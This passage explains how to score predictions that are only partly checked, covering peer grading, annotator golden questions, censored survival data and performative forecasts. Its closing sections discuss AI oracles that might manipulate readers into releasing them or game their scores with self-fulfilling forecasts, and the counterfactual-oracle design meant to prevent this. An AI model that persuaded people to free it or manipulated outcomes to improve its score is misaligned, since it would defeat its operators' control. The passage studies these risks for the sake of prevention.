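The example in which 60% of essays are good shows why. With a constant payment, the minimum rate is 25%, as before, because unchecked students get the constant whatever they report. Suppose instead that unchecked students get R for agreeing with one other student. If everyone reads, each student expects 0.82R, or 0.76R after the cost of effort. If everyone says "good" without reading, each expects 0.58R when there is a check and R when there isn't. Reading leaves everyone better off only if the assistant checks at least 57% of the grades.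 The assistant would have to check 73% to persuade one student to read while all the others keep saying "good".

The payments for agreement reward the behaviour that the checks are meant to prevent. With a constant payment, the other students' behaviour doesn't matter, so a student who distrusts the rest of the class still has a reason to read.

This result depends on strong assumptions, which Xu and colleagues examine. Gao and colleagues hold the payment rule fixed, so the teacher can't respond to a lower check rate by raising the reward. They add up separate payments for each essay, whereas a tournament that ranks students by their total score can motivate more effort for the same money. Above all, they assume that students who make no effort all see exactly the same easily noticed feature of the essay.

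Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion. It applies when students would earn more by coordinating on an easily observed feature than by grading honestly, even if reading took no effort. But if reading took no effort, any positive check rate with a constant payment would make honest grading the best choice. A peer-prediction scheme that meets the theorem's condition is therefore already worse than the smallest amount of spot-checking.

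To compare schemes more generally, they define a scheme's spot check equivalence as the share of tasks that a teacher who knows the correct answers would have to check to motivate people equally well. It is 0 if the scheme does no better than random payments and 1 if it does as well as checking every task. They simulated 50 workers who each did 50 tasks with four possible answers, using error rates from real crowdsourcing data. Five workers did each task, and workers were paid according to how many others they outscored. Rewarding agreement was better than checking 60% of the tasks for keeping effort at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. At low levels of effort, peer prediction did much worse because the other workers' answers were mostly noise.

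The simulated workers who made no effort answered at random, so they had no easily observed feature to coordinate on. Xu and colleagues also assumed that everyone reported what they saw. The simulation and the theorem are therefore compatible. Rewarding agreement can replace many checks when careless people make unrelated mistakes, but it can increase the number needed when they have an easy way to agree. Essay grading looks more like the second case, since everyone can see an essay's length and "good" is an obvious guess. But the evidence from people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were truthful under peer prediction and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

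### Checking one grade more often than the other

When most essays are good, a single check rate requires many checks, because it has to be high enough to outweigh the temptation to say "good" every time. Zarkoob and colleagues reduce that temptation by letting the rate depend on the grade the student reports. Let x_a be the check rate for "good" and x_b the rate for "bad". Students still get R only if the assistant checks and agrees, so each check gives them a chance to earn R.

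A student who always says "good" expects x_a × P_a × R, where P_a is the probability that the assistant calls an essay good. Always saying "bad" gives x_b × P_b × R, where P_b is the probability that the assistant calls it bad. Reading has to beat both guesses, which requires

P_bb × x_b − P_ab × x_a ≥ c/R
P_aa × x_a − P_ab × x_b ≥ c/R.

Raising either rate makes the corresponding guess more attractive, so the other rate may have to rise as well. The lowest possible rates are those at which both conditions hold exactly:

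x_a = (c/R) × P_b / (P_aa × P_bb − P_ab²)
x_b = (c/R) × P_a / (P_aa × P_bb − P_ab²).

Suppose 80% of essays are good, readers are 90% accurate, and the effort is worth 4% of the reward. With a single checking rate, the assistant must check 50% of the grades. With separate rates, checking 10% of the "good" grades and 29% of the "bad" ones is enough. Always guessing "good" and always guessing "bad" then have the same expected reward, about 7.5% of R. Under the single rate, guessing "good" was worth almost three times as much as guessing "bad", so the assistant had to check many more grades to offset that advantage.

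Zarkoob and colleagues prove that, in their model, no other scheme can make careful, honest grading each student's best choice with less work from the assistant. This holds even for schemes in which a student's check rate also depends on the other students' grades.

The table shows the share of essays the assistant must read when three students grade each essay. The first two rows come from the formulas above, and the third comes from the conditions for schemes in which any check counts for all three students.

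| How the assistant checks | 60% good essays, effort worth 6% of reward | 80% good essays, effort worth 4% of reward |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all grades | 25% | 50% |
| Rate depends on the student's own grade | 20% | 18% |
| Rate depends on all three grades, and each check counts for all three students | 21% | 21% |

The saving is large when one grade is much more common than the other, and it disappears when they are equally common. It also shrinks as more students grade each essay, because the assistant has to read each essay often enough for the student with the highest check rate. In the class with 80% good essays, the assistant's workload rises from 18% with three students per essay to between 23% and 24% with ten.

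#### Why the assistant should sometimes ignore a check

The last row of the table is surprising because using each result for all three students increases the total workload, even though it takes no extra work once the assistant has read the essay.

Suppose that two students call an essay good and one calls it bad. The assistant reads the essay 29% of the time, as the "bad" grade requires, and always uses the result to decide whether to reward the student who gave that grade. For the other two, the assistant should use the result only about 35% of the time, so that their overall chance of being checked stays at 10%. If the assistant used it every time, students who said "good" would have more chances to earn the reward, and guessing "good" would become more attractive. The assistant would then have to read more of the essays that students called bad to make it worthwhile for students to read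 carefully.

A teacher may find it hard to explain to a student why there is no reward when the assistant read the essay and agreed with the grade. The teacher might reasonably accept a few more checks to avoid that conversation.

#### Why this doesn't encourage lying

Carelessly basing the choice of which forecasts to check on the reports themselves can reward lying. When checkers concentrated on low probabilities, for example, forecasters responded by reporting 0.5. The two-rate scheme avoids this partly because its only two possible reports are far apart. In the class with 80% good essays, students who have read an essay will report honestly as long as the check rate for "bad" is between about half and seven times the rate for "good". The optimal rate for "bad" is 2.8 times the rate for "good", well inside that range. With probability forecasts, a small change in the report has almost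 no effect on the expected score, so even a slight difference in check rates can give forecasters a reason to change their reports.

Inverse-probability weighting would also keep students honest, but it would remove the saving. The two-rate scheme saves work because the expected reward for a match differs between the two grades. If the teacher divides each reward by its check probability, that difference disappears and "good" is again the better guess. If no single reward can be larger than R, the minimum check rate for both grades then goes back to 50%.

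It also requires the teacher to know the class well. Suppose the teacher sets rates of 10% and 29%, believing that 80% of essays are good, but the true figure is 60%. Students then do best by calling every essay bad without opening it, because that has an expected reward of about 12% of R, while reading is worth about 10.5% after subtracting the effort. A single rate of 50% would have kept them reading. Zarkoob and colleagues extend the scheme to students and assistants who differ in accuracy, but the teacher must then know how accurate each one is.

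Which grade the assistant should check more often depends on what happens to unchecked students. Suppose they get the full reward R and lose it only if a check finds a disagreement. A check can then only hurt a student, so the assistant should check the tempting grade more often. Solving the same conditions swaps the two rates, to 29% for "good" and 10% for "bad". With three students per essay, the assistant would read about 26% of the essays, which is more than 18% but still much less than 50%.

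### What happened in classrooms

In *Mechanical TA*, Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) describe a system that followed this pattern. They used it for three years in a computing course with about 70 students, who wrote a short essay almost every week. In the later versions, three classmates graded each essay, and its mark was the median of their grades. Students started as "supervised" reviewers, and an assistant marked all their reviews. Those who reviewed well enough became "independent" and automatically received 100% for each review unless an assistant checked it.

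Assistants checked a random selection of essays and every essay with a grade of 80% or more, since giving high grades was the easiest way to avoid work. An assistant who found a poor review could also mark the reviewer's earlier reviews. A student could therefore lose marks on many reviews after one check, which made each check a stronger deterrent without requiring more random checks.

Independent students wrote clearly better reviews than supervised students, even though assistants marked only some of the independent students' reviews. The comparison can't show that the checks caused this, because students had to write good reviews to become independent. It is still some evidence against the worry that students stop trying once most of their reviews go unmarked. In the final year, every student became independent and all but one stayed independent. In the first year, when the standard for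 promotion was lower, checks and appeals sent many students back to supervision.

Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown (2024) report in *Mechanical TA 2* on a rebuilt version of the system, used in four later offerings of the course, each with 118 to 194 students. Assistants checked 474 to 934 essays per offering. If every student submitted all 11 assignments, that was at least a fifth of the essays, so peer grading still needed a lot of staff time. The assistants concentrated on essays with suspiciously high grades or large disagreements between graders, and on the work of supervised students.

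In the last two offerings, a statistical model also estimated how much effort each student was making. It could identify students who gave every essay a grade close to the class average, which rewarding agreement does little to discourage. The system's own estimates showed students' dependability as graders improving by up to 36% during a term, but students were also getting practice and feedback. Neither version of the system randomly assigned students to different check rates, so these courses do not test whether effort falls sharply below a threshold check rate.

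### One checked essay, many graders

A teacher can raise the check rate without grading more papers by giving the same checked paper to many students. In *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018), the teacher grades a small number of "probe" papers and mixes them in with the others. Half of the papers each student receives are probes, so the check rate is 50%, but the number of probes doesn't have to grow with the class. The students know how many of their papers are probes but not which ones. This secrecy is essential, as in any random check, but it is harder to maintain in a large class because students who compare their lists may notice that some papers appear on all of them.

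The system uses the probes to estimate how generous each student is and how much their grades vary. It subtracts the estimated generosity from the student's other grades and gives more weight to consistent graders. A student's bonus depends on how much their grades improve the accuracy of the final marks. Regrade requests lead to further checks on papers that are not probes.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared this system with taking the median of the students' grades, using two groups of first-year computing students. The system's final grades were closer to the true ones. But it changed both the students' incentives and the method of calculating final grades. Correcting for generosity could have improved accuracy even if nobody had worked harder, so the experiment doesn't show how much the incentive contributed.

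Companies that pay people to compare AI answers use the same idea when they plant "golden questions", to which they already know the answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers a company that pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on n such questions. In ordinary statistical testing, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the sample grows. Here, annotators take the test into account when deciding how hard to work, and the corresponding rate is 1/√(n log n), which is much slower. Going from 100 golden questions to 10,000 shrinks this quantity only by a factor of about 14.

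The theory also implies that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the ordinary questions. Nearly certain answers reduce the noise in each check, and a similar format prevents annotators from saving their effort for the golden questions. In experiments, such questions revealed more about how annotators behaved than the usual attention checks, which tell people to give a particular answer to show they are reading.

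A company without trusted answers can test whether annotators agree with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyses payment contracts based on either expert checks or self-consistency, treating both as noisy pass-or-fail signals. Self-consistency is cheaper to check but has the same weakness as agreement between students, because annotators can be perfectly consistent without reading the answers, for example by always choosing the longer one.

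## Medical predictions whose outcomes are missing

A teacher can choose which grades to check, but medical researchers usually don't choose which patients' outcomes they see. Patients move away or stop coming to appointments, studies end, and doctors order a test only when something worries them. Because nobody set the probability that each outcome would be observed, researchers who want to divide by it have to estimate it from the records.

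### Patients who leave a study early

Suppose a model predicts each patient's risk of dying within two years. If a patient leaves the study alive after one year, their survival time is right-censored, meaning researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long.

Scoring only the patients whose two-year outcome is known over-represents deaths, even if the decision to leave the study has nothing to do with health. A patient who dies after six months has to stay in the study for only those six months for the outcome to be known, whereas a survivor has to stay for the full two years.

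For example, suppose 1,000 patients join a study, 200 die in the first year, and half of the other 800 then leave. Of the 400 who stay, 100 die in the second year and 300 survive. Half of the 600 known outcomes are deaths, so a model trained on them would learn to predict a risk of 50%. But if the patients who left had the same risk as those who stayed, another 100 of them also died in the second year, and the true risk was 40%.

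In *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*, Graf and colleagues (1999) corrected the Brier loss for this with inverse-probability weighting. They divided each known outcome's loss by the probability that a patient would still be under observation when the outcome became known, which is at death for patients who die and at the end of the two years for survivors. In the example, the 200 early deaths keep a weight of 1, and everyone who stayed for the second year gets a weight of 2. Deaths then count as 200 + 2 × 100 = 400 and survivals as 2 × 300 = 600, so the best report is a 40% chance of death.

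Let G(u) be the probability that a patient is still under observation at time u, and let r be the reported probability of death by time t. A patient who dies at time T, before t, contributes (1 − r)²/G(T). A patient who is still under observation at t contributes r²/G(t), and one who left earlier contributes nothing.

Researchers usually estimate G with the Kaplan-Meier method. For each point at which patients left the study, they calculate the fraction of patients present just before then who stayed, and they multiply these fractions together. The table shows this calculation for four patients.

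| Patient | Reported risk of death within two years | What happened | Brier loss | Estimated G | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | Died at 6 months | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | Left at 12 months | Unknown | – | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | Died at 18 months | 0.25 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.2 | Alive at 24 months | 0.04 | 2/3 | 1.5 |

Three patients were under observation at 12 months and one of them, B, left, so the estimated chance of staying beyond that point is 2/3. Patients C and D therefore each count 1.5 times, and together they stand in for B. Patient A gets no extra weight because A died before anyone left, so A's outcome is no evidence of how B fared afterwards. The weighted average loss is (0.04 + 0.375 + 0.06)/4, or about 0.119.

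### Why one censoring curve for everyone can reward a false forecast

In the four-patient example, everyone has the same estimated chance of staying. For real patients, that chance may depend on covariates, which are recorded characteristics such as age or distance from the hospital. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed that the usual weighted Brier score may then no longer be proper. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, summarize the result as a requirement that censoring be independent of both the outcome and the covariates.

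The argument for weighting breaks at the step where the check probability cancels. Write G(u|x) for the chance that a patient with covariates x is still under observation at time u, and G(u) for the pooled curve that the scorer uses for everyone. A death at time u enters the data with probability G(u|x), and the scorer divides it by G(u). On average, then, each possible death is multiplied by

G(u|x)/G(u),

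and survival to time t is multiplied by G(t|x)/G(t). With the patient's own curve in the denominator, both ratios would be 1. A ratio that stayed the same at all times would also do no harm, since it would scale the whole loss like a uniform check rate. But if a patient is likely to leave sooner than average, the ratio falls over time. Survival, which takes longest to observe, then counts for too little compared with death, and the best report is too high.

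For example, suppose 1,000 patients live near the hospital and another 1,000 live far away. In each group, 200 die in the first year and a quarter of the survivors would die in the second, so every patient's two-year risk of death is 40%. At the end of the first year, a quarter of the survivors who live nearby and three quarters of those who live far away leave the study. Half of all survivors leave, so the pooled curve gives everyone who stays a weight of 2.

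In the distant group, 50 of those who stay die in the second year and 150 survive. With the pooled weights, this group has 300 deaths and 300 survivals, so reporting 50% scores best. The nearby group has 500 weighted deaths and 900 weighted survivals, so reporting about 36% scores best. The average loss is 0.240 for a model that correctly reports 40% for everyone and 0.236 for one that reports the two false figures.

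Leaving is unrelated to dying in this example, and a model that had to report the same risk for all 2,000 patients would still score best by reporting 40%. The false forecast scores better only because the model can distinguish between groups that the weights don't account for.

Rindt and colleagues found a larger error in a simulation of a million patients, whose true chance of having the event by the time of scoring was 33%. One patient in ten never left the study, and the rest mostly left early. A forecast that gave the larger group a 63% chance had a weighted Brier loss of 0.204, better than the true forecast's 0.220.

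Pooling patients from different risk groups can also create a link between leaving early and dying early, even if the two are unrelated within each group. Zobolas and colleagues give the example of high-risk patients who tend both to die sooner and to leave sooner. In the combined data, early leavers are then more likely to be people who would have died early.

### Giving each patient their own weights

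This can be fixed by estimating the chance of staying separately for different kinds of patient. In the example, distant patients who stay would get a weight of 4 and nearby ones a weight of 4/3, and the best report would be 40% for both groups. Gerds and Schumacher (2006) showed that weights from a regression model of censoring give a consistent estimate of the prediction error, which approaches the true value as the sample grows. Censoring and death then need to be independent only among patients with the same covariates.

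The pooled curve has nevertheless remained common. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, call it the usual choice, and the *sksurv.metrics.brier_score* function in scikit-survival, a Python library for survival analysis, still calculates its weights from a single Kaplan-Meier curve.

Kvamme and Borgan found that the choice of weights could change which model looked better. They predicted when customers of KKBox, a music streaming service, would cancel their subscriptions. One model accounted properly for customers whose follow-up had ended, and the other dropped them, which should bias it towards predicting too many cancellations. With pooled weights, the biased model scored better at long horizons, where its bias should have been worst. With weights based on the customers' covariates, it generally scored worse, as expected, except at the longest horizons.

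*On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights* (Prince, Bommert and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of weight in simulations where covariates affected which patients left the study. Weights from a model that included the covariates brought the score closer to the true prediction error than pooled weights did, especially with 100 patients or more.

The weights can matter a lot because censoring is often heavy. Prince and colleagues also analysed records of 121,798 women with breast cancer, and about 93% of the survival times were censored. When few patients remain under observation, the weights can become very large, so researchers often cap them. Kvamme and Borgan give the example of a cap of 100, which means that no patient represents more than 100 people, and Prince and colleagues used a cap of 5 in their simulations. A lower cap makes the score less noisy but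 brings back some of the bias.

A scorer who estimates weights also has to do so without using the forecast under test. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, tested scores that calculate the adjustment for censoring from each model's own predictions. In one simulation, several of these scores ranked the true forecast last of five. When a model's predictions affect the adjustment, false predictions can improve its score, much as they can when a forecaster's report determines whether anyone checks it. The paper's proposed scores use the same censoring curve for every forecast, and they ranked the true forecast first in all four of the paper's settings.

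#### When the covariates reveal who will stay

KKBox's biased model may have kept its advantage at the longest horizons because positivity failed. Kvamme and Borgan followed every customer up to the same date in January 2017, so each customer's starting date limited how long they could be followed. Medical studies that close on a fixed date have the same problem. If a patient joins one year before the study closes, it can record a death during that year but not survival to two years.

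A censoring model that accounts for the starting date will correctly give this patient a zero chance of being under observation at two years. Such patients can then count toward the two-year score only if they die, so the best forecast for each of them is a 100% risk of dying. Kvamme and Borgan solve this by removing all patients who joined too late for two years of follow-up, including those who died. Who counts then depends on the starting date and not on the outcome, so honest forecasts are best again for everyone who remains. The method works only if researchers know when each patient's follow-up would have ended, and it leaves the recent patients' forecasts unscored.

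Weighting also cannot supply outcomes from after the data end. Jonkers and colleagues point out that if a study has followed nobody for longer than two years, a five-year risk has to come from extrapolation.

#### When the reason for leaving is not in the records

Using covariate-specific weights still requires assuming that patients who leave are no sicker or healthier than similar patients who stay. Suppose, in the study of 1,000 patients, that people who feel their health getting worse are more likely to leave. As before, 200 die in the first year, 200 would die in the second, and 400 leave in between. But now 150 of the 200 second-year deaths are among the leavers, so only 50 of the 400 who stay die. Doubling the weight of those who stay gives 300 deaths out of 1,000, an estimated risk of 30%, when the true risk is 40%.

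This error can't be detected from the records, which show 200 early deaths, 400 departures, 50 later deaths and 350 survivors. They would be the same if only 100 patients had been due to die in the second year and half of those who survived the first year had left at random, in which case 30% would be correct. Jonkers and colleagues make the broader point that when an unobserved factor affects both the event and the censoring, the size of the distortion generally can't be determined from the data.

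### Patients whom nobody tests

Selective testing causes similar problems at a single point in time. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 patients and a model that output each patient's exact risk. They then hid some outcomes in five ways and measured how good the model appeared.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease.

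| Whose outcomes are known | Sensitivity and specificity | Positive predictive value | AUROC | How the model's risks appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are hard to predict | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| Mostly patients who are easy to predict | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| Healthy patients twice as often as sick ones | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Too high |
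| Sick patients twice as often as healthy ones | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Too low |

Selecting patients for testing by the model's input features did not affect calibration, because tested patients with a predicted risk of 30% had the same true risk as untested patients with the same prediction. But it changed the mix of easy and hard cases, which changed every measure of how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

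Selection by outcome had the opposite effect. Sensitivity is calculated only from sick patients and specificity only from healthy ones, so changing the balance between the two groups affects neither. The AUROC, which compares pairs of patients, one from each group, was also unchanged. Positive predictive value and calibration were both wrong because they depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC would therefore miss the kind of selection that does the most harm to the probabilities.

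Weighting by the true chance of testing brought every measure back to its correct average in all five cases, but made some measures noisier. When doctors mostly tested hard cases, the weighted AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.87 across simulations, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 when every outcome was known. Corbin and colleagues set the selection probabilities themselves, so these results don't show how easy it is to find the correct weights in a hospital.

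#### The heart patients with normal electrocardiograms

Schubert and colleagues tested what happens when the weights leave out part of what the doctors knew. Their electrocardiogram models had ranked untested patients worse than chance, but nobody knows the true testing probabilities for those patients, so they compared weights in a simulation. In the simulation, a clinical sign that was not available to the model was present in 90% of patients whose disease was invisible on the electrocardiogram and 10% of the others. Doctors tested 90% of the people with the sign.

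The simulation's settings imply that 35% of patients with the most normal-looking electrocardiograms have the disease, compared with 56% of those with the most abnormal. In the normal-looking group, the rate is 75% among tested patients and 14% among untested ones, because doctors test few of these patients unless they have the hidden sign. In the abnormal group, the rate is 56% among both tested and untested patients, because doctors test 90% of the group whether or not they have the sign. A model trained only on tested patients would therefore rank the normal-looking group as more likely to have the disease.

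Weights based only on the electrocardiogram can't correct this. They give every tested patient with the same electrocardiogram the same weight, so 75% of the normal-looking group still have the disease after weighting. The AUROC among untested patients was 0.378 with or without these weights. When Schubert and colleagues instead based the weights on the true testing probabilities, which also depended on the hidden sign, the AUROC rose to 0.638 and the Brier loss fell from 0.325 to 0.183. The model still used only the electrocardiogram to make predictions. Only the training weights depended on the sign, so a hospital that records why doctors ordered a test could use that information for the weights even if it isn't available when the model makes predictions.

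Another approach avoids estimating the testing probabilities by training the model only on disease that an electrocardiogram can show. In the simulation, this gave the same AUROC of 0.638 but a worse Brier loss (0.214), because the model's risk estimates left out disease that an electrocardiogram can't show. Schubert and colleagues also tried this approach on real patients. They trained models on electrocardiograms from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where every patient in the dataset had undergone the invasive examination, and applied them to the untested American patients. Models trained to recognise three kinds of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for predicting serious cardiac events. A model trained on unstable angina, a condition that can leave the electrocardiogram normal, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted risk under that model, 34% had such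 an event within 30 days, compared with 6% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk.

The contrast fits the explanation from the simulation, although cardiac events are again only a substitute for the missing diagnoses. Training on visible disease also requires records that separate the types of disease, and it means no longer trying to find patients whose illness doesn't show on the electrocardiogram.

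### Three conditions for estimated weights

Dunn and Beltran (2026) set out the conditions for this kind of correction in *Beyond survivorship bias*, a paper on drug safety, where companies seldom test compounds they have already rejected as dangerous. The records must include enough of the factors that drove selection. Among cases alike on those factors, selection must not depend on the outcome. Every kind of case must have had some chance of selection (the positivity requirement), and the selection probabilities must be estimated well.

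Positivity is the assumption that the data can test best. Researchers can divide patients by age, symptoms and other recorded factors, and look for groups in which doctors tested nobody or almost nobody. These groups show where the weighted result would rest on little or no evidence. Finding no tests in a group doesn't prove that its patients had no chance of being tested, especially if the group is small.

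It is harder to establish whether the records include enough of the drivers of testing. The data can show that age predicts testing, but they can't rule out that a doctor's unrecorded impression of the patient also influenced it. People who know how the hospital works may be able to list what doctors consider, and researchers can check that list against the records. Adding factors can also make positivity harder to satisfy, as adding the starting date did, because the more precisely the records explain who was tested, the fewer comparable patients there are who could have been either tested or left untested.

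No analysis of the same records can rule out a remaining link between selection and the outcome, because testing for one would require the missing outcomes. For example, the two versions of the 1,000-patient study had identical records but different true risks. Researchers need outside evidence, such as a national death register that covers people who left the study, or the 30-day events that showed the electrocardiogram models had failed.

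#### Adding a few random checks

If researchers choose some of the checks by lottery, they know the selection probabilities because they set them. Unrecorded symptoms cannot affect the lottery, and positivity holds for every case in the draw.

Corbin and colleagues show how a hospital could do this with software that discourages unnecessary blood tests. They trained models on Stanford medical records to predict the results of three common tests. In their simulated deployment, an alert advises the doctor to cancel a test when the predicted result is nearly certain. If doctors follow the advice, only the tests with uncertain results go ahead, and the model's measured AUROC falls by as much as 20% even though the model is no worse. The hospital might then abandon a useful system.

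The solution is to withhold a small share of the alerts at random, say 5%. When an alert is withheld, the doctor carries out the test as planned, and its result counts 20 times. Tests that never qualified for an alert count once. If a doctor sees an alert and orders the test anyway, the scorer ignores the result, because the doctor may have had a reason that isn't in the records. In the simulations, the weighted AUROC matched the true one at every setting, though it became noisier as the share of withheld alerts shrank. The weighted AUROC describes only tests that doctors already wanted to order, since the random selection included no others.

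Some checks are too dangerous to assign at random. A hospital can't perform an invasive heart examination on randomly chosen healthy people to improve a model. But it can often draw a random sample of missing patients and find out what happened to them. In the study of 1,000 patients, researchers could trace a random 40 of the 400 who left and count each one ten times. About 15 of the 40 would have died in the second year if sick patients had been leaving, compared with about 5 if people had left at random. Researchers would have to trace nearly all 40, though, because those hardest to reach may be the ones who died.

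## Forecasts that change their own outcome, scored only when nobody reads them

When a newspaper predicts that a bank will collapse, readers may withdraw their money and bring the bank down. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event. A patient's risk score that stays in a researcher's files is not performative, because it has no effect on whether the patient dies. A forecaster whose predictions are performative can improve their score by making the outcome easier to predict.

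### Why a proper score can reward a false alarm

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes a probability r that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react, and the chance of a run becomes

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Three forecasts are accurate once people have read them: 10%, 60% and 90%. These are called fixed points, because publishing one of them produces exactly the chance it states. The expected Brier loss is the usual formula with the belief p replaced by f(r):

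f(r)[1 − f(r)] + [r − f(r)]².

An ordinary forecaster can't change the first term, which measures how unpredictable the event is. This one can.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. That forecast is slightly too high, and it is disastrous for a bank that would have been fairly safe after an honest forecast of 10%.

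Changing to another proper rule doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases where the only fixed point is not the best report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, a report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both a fixed point and the best report. In their simulations with the quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no events where the forecast has limited influence, they can design a rule whose best report is as close to a fixed point as they like, but they show that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

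Forecasters who learn from experience without planning ahead behave differently. Suppose the newspaper's staff keep refitting the system so that its next forecast matches how often runs followed its latest forecasts. A forecast that starts below 60% then drifts down to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts up to 90%. The system ends up accurate either way, but in the second case its forecasts have put the bank in serious danger.

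### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed scoring a forecast only when nobody has read it. The paper is about oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. A very capable oracle might still find an answer that persuades people to release it, and if release brought the highest possible reward, that would be its best answer.

The counterfactual oracle answers first. A random draw then hides the answer from everyone with a small probability e, an event called an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer. Otherwise, the operators give the oracle a score of zero and shut it down before they read its answer.

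Suppose the bank has a 5% chance of a run when nobody publishes a forecast. After an erasure, the chance is 5% whatever the oracle answered, so the expected loss is

e × [0.05 × 0.95 + (r − 0.05)²].

The oracle's best answer is 5%. Announcing that a run is certain would still cause a panic if people read it, but the oracle would gain nothing, because its score is zero whenever people read its answer. When nobody reads the answer, saying a run is certain has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.0475 for the honest answer.

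In a plain random spot-check of replication forecasts, checking a forecast doesn't change whether the study replicates. Here the erasure changes the world the forecast is about, so the checked cases can't stand in for the unchecked ones. Dividing the score by e can't fix this, because a forecast of what happens after people have read the answer has no chance of being scored. The design leaves those cases out deliberately, since scoring them would bring back the reward for manipulation.

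#### What has to be independent of the answer

The argument assumes that, given an erasure, the outcome does not depend on what the oracle said. So the answer must stay sealed until someone has recorded the outcome, and the oracle must be unable to influence the automatic scorer. As with any random check, the draw must also be independent of the answer and unpredictable to the oracle.

People can break the condition by accident. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle does best by forecasting a world in which people may have read the second oracle's answer. If separate draws give each answer a 1% chance of erasure, people would read the second answer after 99% of the first oracle's erasures. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. The same problem would arise if two companies ran their own oracles on the same question, unless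 they agreed to use a single draw for both.

The oracle's users also have to find out the actual outcome after a forecast is erased. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must be willing to test the treatment without having seen the forecast. Otherwise there is no outcome to score, and the forecasts they do read are worthless.

### When reading the answer makes it wrong

The oracle's honest answer can mislead its readers, because it describes what would have happened if nobody had read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies made profits from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted profit.

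The network learned only from erasures, and its error in those cases fell to zero, so it predicted 6 for a company that would have made 6. But once investors and customers had read the prediction, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate after publication, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the training doesn't reward the network for predicting it. More training doesn't help, because the formula gives a mean squared error of about 19 across all 26 companies for published predictions even from a perfectly trained network.

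The size of the gap depends on how strongly people react. In the bank example, publishing the oracle's 5% forecast would raise the chance of a run only to about 8.5%. Armstrong points out in the post *Predicting perverse donors* that we expect similar outcomes with and without a prediction because we assume the prediction won't change behaviour much. That assumption is weakest for the surprising and important forecasts that people most want.

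Sometimes people want a forecast because reading it can help them change the outcome. Suppose an oracle predicts a large epidemic, officials read the prediction and impose social distancing, and few people fall ill. The prediction correctly described what would have happened without the warning, which is what the officials needed to know. But a hospital that used the same number to decide how many beds to prepare would have prepared far too many. Users can measure how far the predictions they read differ from what later happened, as long as the comparison never affects the oracle's score.

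In a 2019 post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 for useful questions to ask such oracles and admitted that an answer might mean nothing to its readers, because "it's about another world, that we don't inhabit". One of his own suggestions was a way to choose among a million research projects. The users commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year and comparing their work if the oracle's answer is erased unread. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat the others. Most of what makes a research team good doesn't depend on whether anyone has read the forecast, so the answer should still hold reasonably well when people do read it.

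### Waiting for rare erasures

Users lose an answer with every erasure, so they will want erasures to be rare. But the oracle gets feedback only when an answer is erased. Suppose it needs 100 scored outcomes to learn the frequency of some event, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when the frequency is near 50%.

| Chance of erasure | Questions needed for 100 scores, on average | Time at one question a day |
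|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | Under 3 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 27 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 274 years |

At the lowest rate, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 questions will produce no feedback. Asking many questions at once helps, because one erasure can cover all of them.

A participant in the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* argued that slow learning is also dangerous, because an untrained oracle gives more or less random answers, people read nearly all of them, and one might happen to persuade its readers to release the system. Another participant replied that the chance of this happening at random is infinitesimal, and that nothing in the training makes it more likely. The reply seems right for an oracle that outputs a single probability, but it's less reassuring for one that writes long texts and has already learned from other data how to be persuasive.

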